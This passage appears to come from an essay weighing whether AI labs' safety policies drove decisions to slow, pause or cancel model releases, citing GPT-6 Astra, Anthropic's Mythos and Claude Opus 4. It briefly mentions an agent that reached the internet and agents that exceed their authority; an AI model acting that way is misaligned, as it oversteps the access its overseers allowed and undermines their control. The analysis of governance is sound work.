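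The slowdown of GPT-6 Astra is the decision most likely to have been caused by a policy. Astra hadn't harmed anybody, and customers wanted it, but OpenAI acted when its tests could no longer rule out a rating it had defined in advance. However, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June over similar fears about cyberattacks, even though its voluntary policy has no threshold for those. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. OpenAI's leaders might also have acted without a threshold. Even if they would have, the threshold probably affected when OpenAI acted and which safeguards it added.

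The September pause is hard to judge because, since June, OpenAI had begun to write down the assumptions behind its training runs and had also been through a public scandal. Either could explain why it reacted so differently to an agent that reached the internet. It is also unclear why OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had a formal process for reviewing launches, but it also had a commercial reason to cancel, since no business wants an agent that exceeds its authority.

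An earlier case shows how a policy can change a release without stopping it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger stronger protections under Anthropic's policy, after evaluators found that it might help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic added the protections it required and launched the model. Under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic had also committed to defining the next safety level, including detailed warning signs, before reaching this one. That commitment could have delayed the release, but Anthropic changed it in October 2024, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, and released Opus 4 without publishing the warning signs.
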